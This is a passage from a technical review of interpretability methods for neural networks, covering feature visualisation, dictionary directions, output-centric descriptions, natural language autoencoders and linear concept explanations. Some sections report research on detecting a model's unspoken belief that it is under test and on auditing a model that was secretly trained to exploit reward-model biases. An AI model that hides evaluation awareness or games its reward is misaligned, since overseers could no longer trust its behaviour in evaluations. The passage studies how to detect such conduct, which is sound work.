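Even so, the text and the drawings differed in more than form. "At least six neighbours" is a general statement, whereas a drawing shows one particular arrangement, and the viewer must work out which parts are essential. Participants were also told to consider whether the explanation would apply to all nodes of the class, which favours a rule over an example. The result is also only a preference, and nobody checked whether the people who preferred text could predict the network's output better. That is a large gap, given the result on confidence in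 Colin and colleagues' study.

Outside the survey, GnnXemplar's rules matched the network's predictions for 78 to 93 per cent of nodes, depending on the dataset. The three competing methods reached at most 56 per cent on the datasets where they worked. This is little evidence about words versus pictures, because the competitors all rely on subgraphs that recur within a class and so look for different patterns from GnnXemplar. The survey's results may not apply to image networks either, because a photograph of a dog is much easier to take in at a glance than a neighbourhood of several hundred linked nodes.

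### Patterns without names

Words may be the wrong medium for some features. Ordinary language has many names for objects but far fewer for textures, curves and arrangements, so a description of a feature that responds to one of these has to be vague, long or slightly wrong. Feature 9984, with its diagonal composition, is an example. The user study of DEXTER is consistent with this, since DEXTER's worded prompts did worse than learned vectors on shape, colour and texture.

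People do seem able to learn patterns of this kind from pictures. Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted responses reasonably well in most layers, including early ones that respond to stripes, colours and textures. Participants only had to recognise the pattern in another photograph, not name it.

Language can describe early layers better than this might suggest. In AlexNet's lowest layer, Network Dissection's labels did badly, but crowdworkers accepted most of the labels that people had written. However, the crowdworkers judged these labels only against the images that most activated the units, so the labels may look better than they are.

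Pictures also fail for many of the features that are hard to describe. The channels that Borowski and colleagues' participants found hardest had very varied reference images or responded to something that matched no human concept. In Colin and colleagues' study, the networks with poorly described features were also the ones whose features people had trouble locating. The argument from missing names applies best to features that people can point to but not describe. Colin and colleagues show that such features exist, but not how common they are.

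Vagueness in textual explanations comes only partly from language itself. GPT-4's phrase "related to" leaves the limits of a description open, but GnnXemplar's rule about six neighbours sets a definite limit. Words can express numbers, alternatives and exceptions more exactly than a picture can. For example, a viewer shown a photograph of a car next to one of a cat cannot tell whether the unit needs both or either, while the phrase "cat or car" specifies that either is enough.

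### What the viewer adds to a picture

The opposite argument is that a picture needs interpretation, so two people can take different explanations from the same image and never notice. There is quite strong evidence of this for optimised images. Before and after their main experiments, Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive some of these images seemed as explanations of a channel's response to photographs. The ratings ranged very widely and were neutral on average. A few people said optimised images were exhausting to understand, and four trusted their gut feeling more than careful thought.

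The experiment with covered photographs shows the same disagreement in people's choices. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often two people who had seen the same type of reference made the same choices, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People scored 0.33 after seeing natural examples, 0.28 with no references, and only 0.14 after seeing optimised images. Without references, people may simply have followed similar habits, such as looking for the main object. Optimised images seem to have led people to depart from these habits in different ways, without making them more accurate than natural examples did.

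The argument is weaker for photographs. People agreed more about them, and viewers can't be free to interpret them in any way they like if 92 per cent of the predictions are right. But people can predict correctly with the wrong idea of what a unit detects. One person may think that a unit detects dogs and another that it detects fur, and both will choose a photograph of a poodle over one of a bus. Their predictions will differ only when they see something like the spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

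Colin and colleagues' participants had to put their ideas into words, which could reveal differences of this kind. The average similarity between their descriptions was 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the network. These figures are hard to interpret by themselves, because unrelated short sentences usually have some similarity too, and "dog" and "fur" would count as fairly similar although they lead to different predictions. Still, the differences between networks suggest that people settle on the same interpretation more readily for some features than for others, even with three visual aids.

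Textual explanations still require interpretation, as the phrase "related to" shows, but they make that interpretation public. Another researcher can test the claim "dog fur" on images of cats, spoons and shaved dogs, which isn't possible with an impression that someone formed from a picture and never shared.

One of Armgaan and colleagues' cases shows how the two forms can work together, with a written rule revealing an oddity and drawings explaining it. In a graph of users of a question-and-answer site, both active and inactive users tend to be linked to active ones. Yet according to the rule GnnXemplar generated for inactive users, at least half of their neighbours are inactive. This looked like a mistake, so the researchers drew the neighbourhoods of some inactive users, once with the true labels and once with the network's predictions. The drawings showed that the network wrongly classified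 many of the active neighbours as inactive, which meant the rule described the network correctly.

### Varying only the form

Borowski and colleagues came close to the experiment needed to settle these arguments, because they kept the channel fixed and changed only the type of reference image. But neither they nor Zimmermann and colleagues gave participants a written description. Colin and colleagues asked participants to write descriptions but did not test how well readers could use them. Armgaan and colleagues compared text with pictures but measured only preference. None of these studies shows whether a person who reads "dog fur" can predict a unit's response better than one who has seen nine photographs or an optimised image.

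The clicking task would suit such a comparison. Researchers could choose a few hundred features and show each group of participants only a written description, only an optimised image, only natural examples or only synthesised samples, without heatmaps. Everyone would then click on the same new photographs. Researchers would still have to decide whose description to use, because a bad one would make written explanations in general seem less useful. Including one description by a person who had studied the feature and another by an automatic method would help to separate the effect of the description's quality from the effect of using words. The photographs should also include some that activate the feature only moderately, since the difference between "dog" and "dog fur" hardly matters for the strongest examples.

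## Focus and the part of the network explained

Researchers study focus by keeping the form of explanation fixed and changing which part of the network they explain. They also have to choose whether to explain what activates that part or how it affects the network's output.

### Neurons against dictionary directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with directions from a dictionary, which is a set of directions that an algorithm learns from a layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder learns one kind of dictionary, but they used an older method, non-negative matrix factorisation. It puts the activations for n images into a matrix A, with one row per image, and looks for two matrices Z and D without negative entries that minimise

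‖A − ZDᵀ‖

Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives how much of each direction is present in one image. Colin and colleagues chose this method because the neurons they studied never output negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder can learn directions that no activation in such a layer could have.

Researchers took 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired each neuron with a direction in its layer's activation space. For each neuron, they collected the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, the paired direction might respond only to cats.

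Participants then did a task from Borowski and colleagues, choosing which of two new photographs matched nine that strongly excited a neuron or a direction. One group saw photographs selected for neurons, and another saw ones selected for directions. Of the 481 people recruited for three experiments, 392 completed them successfully.

| Experiment | Correct, neurons | Correct, directions |
|---|---|---|
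| ResNet50, usual contrast images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched contrast images | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched contrast images | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues drew the weakly exciting photographs from the same categories as the strongly exciting ones, or from related categories, to stop people from guessing by elimination. For ResNet50, directions' lead over neurons grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because different people took part. Another possible reason is that elimination had helped people most with the neurons they didn't understand. Colin and colleagues think matching the categories only partly worked.

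The researchers tested whether directions are easier to recognise simply because the network makes little use of them, by estimating how sensitive the class score was to each neuron and each direction. They found no significant difference in ResNet50, and in VGG16 the score was slightly more sensitive to the directions.

People did about equally well on ResNet50 and VGG16 when shown neurons, but better on ResNet50 when shown directions (85.1 against 81.5 per cent, p = 0.016). Colin and colleagues explain this by superposition. They measured how far each direction was concentrated in a single neuron, using the same sparsity formula that Wehrheim and colleagues applied to parts of dogs. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50 spreads its directions over more neurons and looks worse when people see one neuron at a time.

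Colin and colleagues therefore warn against ranking networks by their neurons alone. The warning applies to the 2023 study of nine networks, in which none of the newer ones was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. The newer networks may have features that are just as clear but less aligned with neurons. But two networks and a gap of 0.05 are not enough to show that superposition is the cause. The experiments also tested only directions learned from the images that most strongly activate a single neuron, and a dictionary for a whole layer might do better or worse.

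### What excites a unit and what the unit does

These experiments concern only what excites a unit. To find out what a unit does, researchers have to change its activation and see what happens to the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". A list of texts that excite the Texas feature could not have shown that the model uses it in this way.

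Most automatic descriptions of features nevertheless come only from exciting texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, start from the output instead. A language model ends with a matrix U that converts the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their simplest method multiplies a feature's direction v by this matrix,

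s = Uv

and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If these are "euros", "dollars" and "pounds", the feature probably makes the model more likely to name a currency. Another method runs the model with and without an artificial increase in the feature's activation, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. A language model then turns the list into a description.

The multiplication needs no dataset and takes almost no compute, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output. It should therefore be least reliable for features in early layers, whose effects depend on what later layers do with them. Running the model includes those layers, but the result can depend on the text and on how much the researcher raises the activation.

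Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions of a feature predicted the inputs that excite it and the text the model produces when researchers amplify it. Descriptions based on the inputs that excite a feature often missed its effect on the output, which descriptions based on outputs captured better. Combining the two worked best on both tests. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues had so little success using GPT-4's descriptions to choose neurons to intervene on, since those descriptions came entirely from texts that excited the neurons.

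Output-based descriptions also helped to find inputs that activate features previously thought to be "dead", or never to fire. This could be useful in practice, because methods that start from examples that activate a feature leave such features unlabelled.

### Which forms can show an effect on the output

An optimised image of an inner unit shows only what excites it. Olah and colleagues had to add attribution scores to their images to show how each channel affected a classification. (If the unit is itself a class output, the question doesn't arise.)

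Text can just as easily describe what activates a feature ("fires on the names of states") as how the feature affects the model's output ("makes city names more likely"). But a short label often doesn't specify which it describes. The label "currencies" might mean that a feature fires after the word "euro" or that it makes the model write "euro", and these claims need different tests.

Synthesised samples can show an effect on the output if the researcher also records the output, as Augustin and colleagues did for the fiddler crab. But adding sand to the image changes many units at once, so comparing the two images does not isolate the neuron's effect. In a generative model, researchers can increase the unit's activation directly, and the resulting picture or text is the output. Szokalski and Modrzejewski did this for feature 9984 of their diffusion model, and the steered images lacked the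 diagonals seen in the optimised ones. Either the steering was too weak, or the patterns that activate this feature differ from its effect on the output.

### Describing a whole activation vector

Many features can be active at once, so even with perfect feature labels, the reader must still work out what a layer represents at a given moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead describe the entire activation vector. Each description covers one layer at one token of one text. The method does not explain a unit across many inputs or show which part of the vector led to which phrase in the description.

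A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both derived from the model under study. The verbaliser is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a description z of a few short passages. The reconstructor is a copy that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with a constant term turns its last activation into an estimate of the original vector. With all activations h scaled to length 1, the loss is the average of

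‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The arrangement resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the coefficients.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with a description as the input and the true activation as the target. The verbaliser is harder to train because its output consists of words, and a gradient cannot pass through a choice between words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished text. The reward is the negative of the reconstruction error,

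r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖²

In the versions released for openly available models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The researchers applied a logarithm to the error and added a penalty for departing from the verbaliser's original writing style.

An untrained copy of the model produces nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received such an input. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and wrote summaries of the four or five features that a language model would be using to predict the next token. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of the snippets, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The summaries are guesses, since Claude was given the text but not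 the activations.

To measure success, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If activations have a mean squared distance of 0.5 from their average and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The warm start alone reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. For Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, this stage took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors.

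### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits repeatedly, which suggests the model planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

To test this, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two estimates, Δ, is a direction that should lead from the rabbit plan to the mouse plan. They added it to the model's activation at the line break,

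h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly half, because some completions were incoherent. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

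Since the edited text contained "mouse", the direction may simply have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward. When a user then asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit added no numbers to the text. The result is fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

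### Whether a good reconstruction means a true description

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, presents it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld object that the training does not support such a reading. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The score of a description depends on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original.
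2. To reconstruct an activation, the reconstructor only needs a text that identifies it, meaning one that distinguishes it from other activations.
3. A text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.
4. A description is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the description assigns to it.
5. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the description is faithful.

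Suppose a description says that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. If someone replaced the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

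The argument is sound about what the score can prove, but it does not show how often identification succeeds with false statements in practice. An experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-7B suggests that it can succeed even when almost all the statements are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares a warm start that uses Claude's ordinary guesses, for example that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs, with one that uses deliberately implausible guesses, for example that a baking recipe is about dogs. The autoencoder with the implausible start reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Even with the ordinary start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training.

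Presumably the verbaliser and reconstructor had learned to use false statements as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. But if "dogs" stands for baking, it will still stand for baking after paraphrasing or translation, so these tests can't show whether the descriptions are true when read in the ordinary way.

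In another experiment, they deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would be expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness in topic, since true claims are usually the closest. They also point out that the experiment covered only claims about the text and none about the model's reasoning. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which doesn't suggest that it did much to favour true claims.

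Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use other methods besides the score to back up their case studies. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492, but the model ignored it and reported the correct sum, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an analysis based on sparse-autoencoder features supported this.

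Descriptions of something nobody can observe are harder to back up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested but doesn't mention it. They described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. The share of aware transcripts was 4 per cent in a set of ordinary programming sessions and above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the share and steering it away lowered it, as expected. More realistic prompts left the share unchanged or lowered it.

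Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness of a test. Šekrst and Geld think the experiments show only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. A state that represents artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. This alternative remains open, but steering makes it somewhat less likely, because the researchers could change the share without changing the prompt. Šekrst and Geld recommend applying the rhyme experiment to the doubtful part of a description. If editing that part doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score doesn't support it. If the edit does affect the reconstruction, researchers can steer with the resulting difference and check whether the model behaves as the description implies.

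*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives further reason to distrust the score. Mossing also worked on the original method, so the evaluation is not independent, but some of the results are unfavourable. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and repeatedly tested how informative the descriptions were. Results on every test improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible technique for solving a maths problem, and less informative about when a book was written, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor more.

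They also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final phase of training. This made claims about the input text considerably more accurate, but a longer phase made the descriptions vague. This training wouldn't help with claims about the model's reasoning, because the language model that judged the claims could only check them against the text.

### Whether the verbaliser only restates the text

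A true description may contain nothing beyond the text the model was reading. The reconstructor is made from the same layers that produced the activation, so a description that repeated the text would let it reconstruct the activation very well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found sentences from the input in some descriptions. They point out that descriptions are too short to repeat most inputs in full. But an activation may depend mainly on the last few sentences of the input, which would easily fit.

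Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used "taboo" models, which are copies of a language model fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Each of four base models had three copies, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and their activations were described by the verbaliser already trained for the base model. Over the shared text, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

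The taboo result is more convincing than a similar one from the original paper, because its verbaliser came from a model that had never learned the secret. There, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. An AI agent with the verbaliser's descriptions could identify this as the cause of the model's behaviour without the training data, which agents with a sparse autoencoder could not reliably do. But that verbaliser was a copy of the secretly trained model, so it may have drawn on what it learned about those biases in training.

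Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions contain information that the model can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B a text and asked for its author's age group or native language, or the period in which it was written. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately when it received descriptions of its own activations instead of the text, so the descriptions do more than copy the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better with the text alone, which shows that a capable enough model can infer the information from the text.

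Another of their tests concerns the cause of an answer, which is closer to what Šekrst and Geld ask for. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If the model answered wrongly, they removed the square and checked whether the answer changed. A judge had to infer from the description alone whether the square had influenced the model. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped much. According to Bazzani and Mossing, another group found that these descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

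Together, the experiments refute the claim that the verbaliser only restates its input. They give much less support to its descriptions of why the model acted, because the verbaliser can name a secret word contained in an activation without describing what the activation does.

The choice of layer also affects what a description can contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to reward models when they used a layer just before the middle of the secretly trained model, but not when they used a layer two thirds of the way through. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments with six taboo models, a verbaliser trained on layer 24 named the secret word more often when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They then trained a version that receives activations from 28 layers at once, and it matched or beat the original on most tests. This version has a wider focus, but its reward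 still depends on reconstructing layer 24 alone.

### Labelling single features with a verbaliser

A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction in the same space as the activations, so researchers can also give it to a verbaliser. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried this with features of Gemma-3-27B. They call some of the labels passable, because these labels matched the texts that activated the feature most strongly and sometimes resembled the label from the usual method. Using a verbaliser is also cheaper than asking a leading language model to compare examples, and it doesn't depend on which examples the researcher selects. Lin and Chanin stress that their trial was unscientific and that they don't know why the method sometimes works.

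The main doubt is that the verbaliser learned to describe whole activations, and a single direction is only one component of an activation. Experiments with other unusual vectors offer some reassurance. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined the activations of three words, as in

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

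and gave the result to the verbaliser. Across four models, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", and they almost never mentioned the word that had been subtracted. When the researchers counted only the cases in which the activation for "woman", or its equivalent, never led to the expected word by itself, the figure was still 77 to 82 per cent.

Such a combination is still similar to an ordinary activation, because whatever all three activations have in common is added twice and subtracted once, so it remains in the result. A feature's direction may contain none of it. The difference between two models' activations is a closer comparison to a feature's direction, because the common part mostly cancels. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the base model's activations from those of taboo models and recovered the secret word for most of them. But a secret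 word is a strong and simple signal produced by a whole fine-tuning run, and many features are not strong or simple.

The reconstructor has not helped to check the labels. Lin and Chanin gave it existing feature labels and compared the resulting vectors with the features' directions, but the scores were almost always very bad. Low scores don't show that the labels were wrong, because the reconstructor produces a whole activation. If that activation were made up of 25 equally strong directions at right angles to each other, its cosine similarity to any one of them would be only 1/√25, or 0.2. Comparing an existing label with the verbaliser's own description worked somewhat better, but this measures only whether the two texts agree.

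It is also unclear whether such a label describes the text that came before, what the model is about to write, or a mixture of the two, because the verbaliser's warm start used summaries written to help predict a text's next token. The tests that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used could distinguish these possibilities by checking each label against new texts and against the effect of amplifying the feature. Lin and Chanin report neither test, and invite other researchers to supply proper experiments and a theory of why the method works.

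## Scope and the share of behaviour covered

A label can pass both of these tests and still describe only a small part of what a unit does, because each test covers only the inputs and activation levels the researcher chose. An explanation can be narrow because it holds for only one input, only the strongest activations, or only one meaning of a unit that has several.

An explanation that is broad in one of these respects can be narrow in another. A natural language autoencoder's explanation may cover several topics, but it applies to only one token of one text. The neuron counterfactuals of Augustin and colleagues each concern a single photograph, so the one of the fiddler crab and its sand does not show whether the neuron also responds to gravel or to something unrelated to beaches.

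### Ten images and two descriptions

In this invented example, a researcher records a unit's activation on ten images and considers two descriptions of the unit.

| Image | Activation | Fits "dog" | Fits "dog or wheel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's snout | 9 | yes | yes |
| Car wheel | 8 | no | yes |
| Whole dog | 5 | yes | yes |
| Car from the side | 4 | no | yes |
| Cat's face | 2 | no | no |
| Bicycle | 2 | no | yes |
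| Four other images | 0 | no | no |

If the unit counts as firing at 5 or more, it fires for the snout, the wheel and the whole dog. "Dog" fits two of these images and no others, so its overlap score is 2/3 (0.67). "Dog or wheel" fits all three but also the car and the bicycle, so it scores 3/5 (0.60). At a threshold of 4, the unit also fires for the car, so "dog" drops to 2/4 (0.50) and "dog or wheel" rises to 4/5 (0.80). Correlation needs no threshold, and over all ten images it is 0.81 for "dog or wheel" and 0.62 for "dog".

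The three tests use the same unit and the same descriptions, and differ only in scope. A researcher who reports that "dog" did better than the rival description should therefore say at which activation levels it did.

### Whether weak activations matter

Explaining only the strongest activations would be reasonable if the network made little use of the others. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on a ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each photograph in ImageNet's validation set. The impact Iᵢ of the channel on photograph i is the average of the two changes, each as a share of the network's total. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the channel, and computed how much of the impact came from the top fraction β:

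TI(β) = (sum of |Iᵢ| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |Iᵢ| over all photographs)

If every photograph mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β.

| Photographs included | Share of all photographs | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

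MILAN bases its descriptions on the top 15 images, which account for about 0.25% of a channel's impact. The share is small because there are so few images, even though each has almost nine times the impact of an average one.

The exact shares are less certain than the general result, because zero is not a neutral value. If a channel's activation is about 0.4 on most photographs, setting it to zero changes the activation on all of them, even where the channel carries no particular information. Replacing the activation with its average, as Oikarinen and Weng do in a later test, would avoid this. The sum also includes changes in loss too small to alter any classification. Even without these problems, 15 photographs out of 50,000 would probably not be enough to explain a channel.

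### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng's own method, Linear Explanations, fits the whole range of activations. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum,

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is the probability that image x shows concept c, and w is the concept's weight. The probabilities come from a dataset's labels or from SigLIP. The method first fits weights for all concepts at once, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. It then builds a shorter explanation one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and adds the most useful one. It stops at ten concepts, or when another would raise the correlation with the true activations by less than 0.02.

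For the ten invented images, the best-fitting weights give 7 · dog + 4.7 · wheel. The correlation is 0.84, compared with 0.81 for "dog or wheel", because the weights reflect the unit's stronger response to dogs than to things with wheels. Oikarinen and Weng found a similar pattern in neuron 136 of the ResNet-50, which responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Its explanation begins with snowmobiles, skis and sleds, whereas earlier methods identified only the snow and missed the dogs.

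To test the explanations, a different SigLIP model predicted each neuron's activations on 10,000 new photographs, and CLIP did the same in another run. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and true activations.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP predicts | ResNet-50, CLIP predicts | ViT-B/16, SigLIP predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.08 | n/a |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.10 | n/a |
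| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Linear Explanations, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The SigLIP version lost the most when CLIP made the predictions, so it had benefited from using two related models, but it stayed ahead. It also benefits from longer explanations, which for the ResNet-50 contain between four and five concepts on average, compared with only one for its competitors. Length can't be the whole reason for its lead, since it also came first in the later study with human raters, which allowed it only one concept.

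Even a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how close the network's loss stayed to the original. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average. By this measure, the explanations capture very little of what a neuron contributes. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty comes from neurons that have no simple explanation.

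Some neurons may have a simple explanation that a weighted sum can't express. For a neuron that responds to grass only near animals, a sum of "grass" and "animals" would predict a moderate activation for an empty lawn, while the formula "grass AND animals" would correctly predict no activation.

### Separate formulas for separate levels

La Rosa and colleagues also use such formulas, but write a separate one for each range of activation. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, collects all a neuron's non-zero activations over a labelled dataset and sorts them into five bands with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values. For each band, it marks the pixels where the activation falls inside the band, then searches for the three-concept formula whose region overlaps most with those pixels. In the invented example, a band from 8 to 9 would contain the snout and the wheel,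 and a band from 4 to 5 would contain the whole dog and the car.

The original algorithm takes over an hour per search, so running five searches per neuron would be very slow. La Rosa and colleagues therefore use the sizes and outer limits of the labelled regions to compute an upper limit on each formula's score, and skip formulas that can't have the highest score. The search then scores 129 formulas per neuron on average instead of about 39,700 and takes less than two minutes, with no loss in quality.

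In a ResNet18, the average overlap fell steadily from 0.27 for the lowest band to 0.09 for the highest. This does not show that weak activations are easier to explain, because most formulas for the lowest band were lists such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fit almost any photograph. The search also produced such formulas for untrained networks, so it probably returns them when activations have no particular meaning. La Rosa and colleagues found them in 93 per cent of the lowest bands and 37 per cent of the second-lowest, but hardly ever in the three highest.

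Where the formulas were informative, lower bands tended to match general things such as buildings or sky, and higher bands more specific objects. Weaker activations often came from the area around the object that activated the neuron most strongly. La Rosa and colleagues read the formulas for 128 neurons and judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas had found for the strongest activations. Some increase was inevitable, because an unrelated concept is more likely to appear in five formulas than in one. La Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. A single label could cover the whole range only for the remaining 15 per cent, which responded to related concepts at every level.

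These results are compatible with the finding that weak activations matter. Small changes in a neuron's background level may affect the network's loss without corresponding to anything a person could name. If so, no written description can cover the whole range of activations, and an accurate one would give the activation level below which it no longer applies. Oikarinen and Weng object that fifteen interacting concepts are hard to understand, and believe that a weighted sum of far fewer concepts is about as complete. This comparison is untested, because their simulation test did not include La Rosa and colleagues' method.

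### Several images for one neuron

Another way to find a unit's different meanings is to sort the inputs that excite it into groups and explain each group separately. In their 2016 paper *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues did this for optimised images. For the class "bell pepper", they took about 1,300 training photographs and recorded a late layer's activations for each. They reduced these activations to two dimensions, so that similar photographs lay close together, and grouped them into ten clusters with k-means. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimisation from this average instead of from noise. For a neuron inside the network, they clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated it most.

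The method produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers. For "movie theater", it produced images of rows of seats and of a building seen from outside. Neurons in the first two layers had no clearly different facets, but those in higher layers had increasingly varied ones. The image for one neuron in a late layer combined a turtle with a scuba diver. The natural images that activated this neuron most strongly also included whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may detect "something underwater". As with logical formulas, a person has to decide whether the results show several meanings or one.

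The researcher also sets the number of images by hand, so a neuron with two facets gets as many pictures as one with twenty. The starting image does not fully determine the result. When Nguyen and colleagues started from images of stuffed or sliced peppers, the optimiser produced a whole pepper. The network may be insensitive to the stuffing, or the optimiser may tend towards the more common form. In another case, starting images of a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. Nguyen and colleagues judged the results by eye and did not measure how many facets the method found or missed.

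### Several descriptions for one unit

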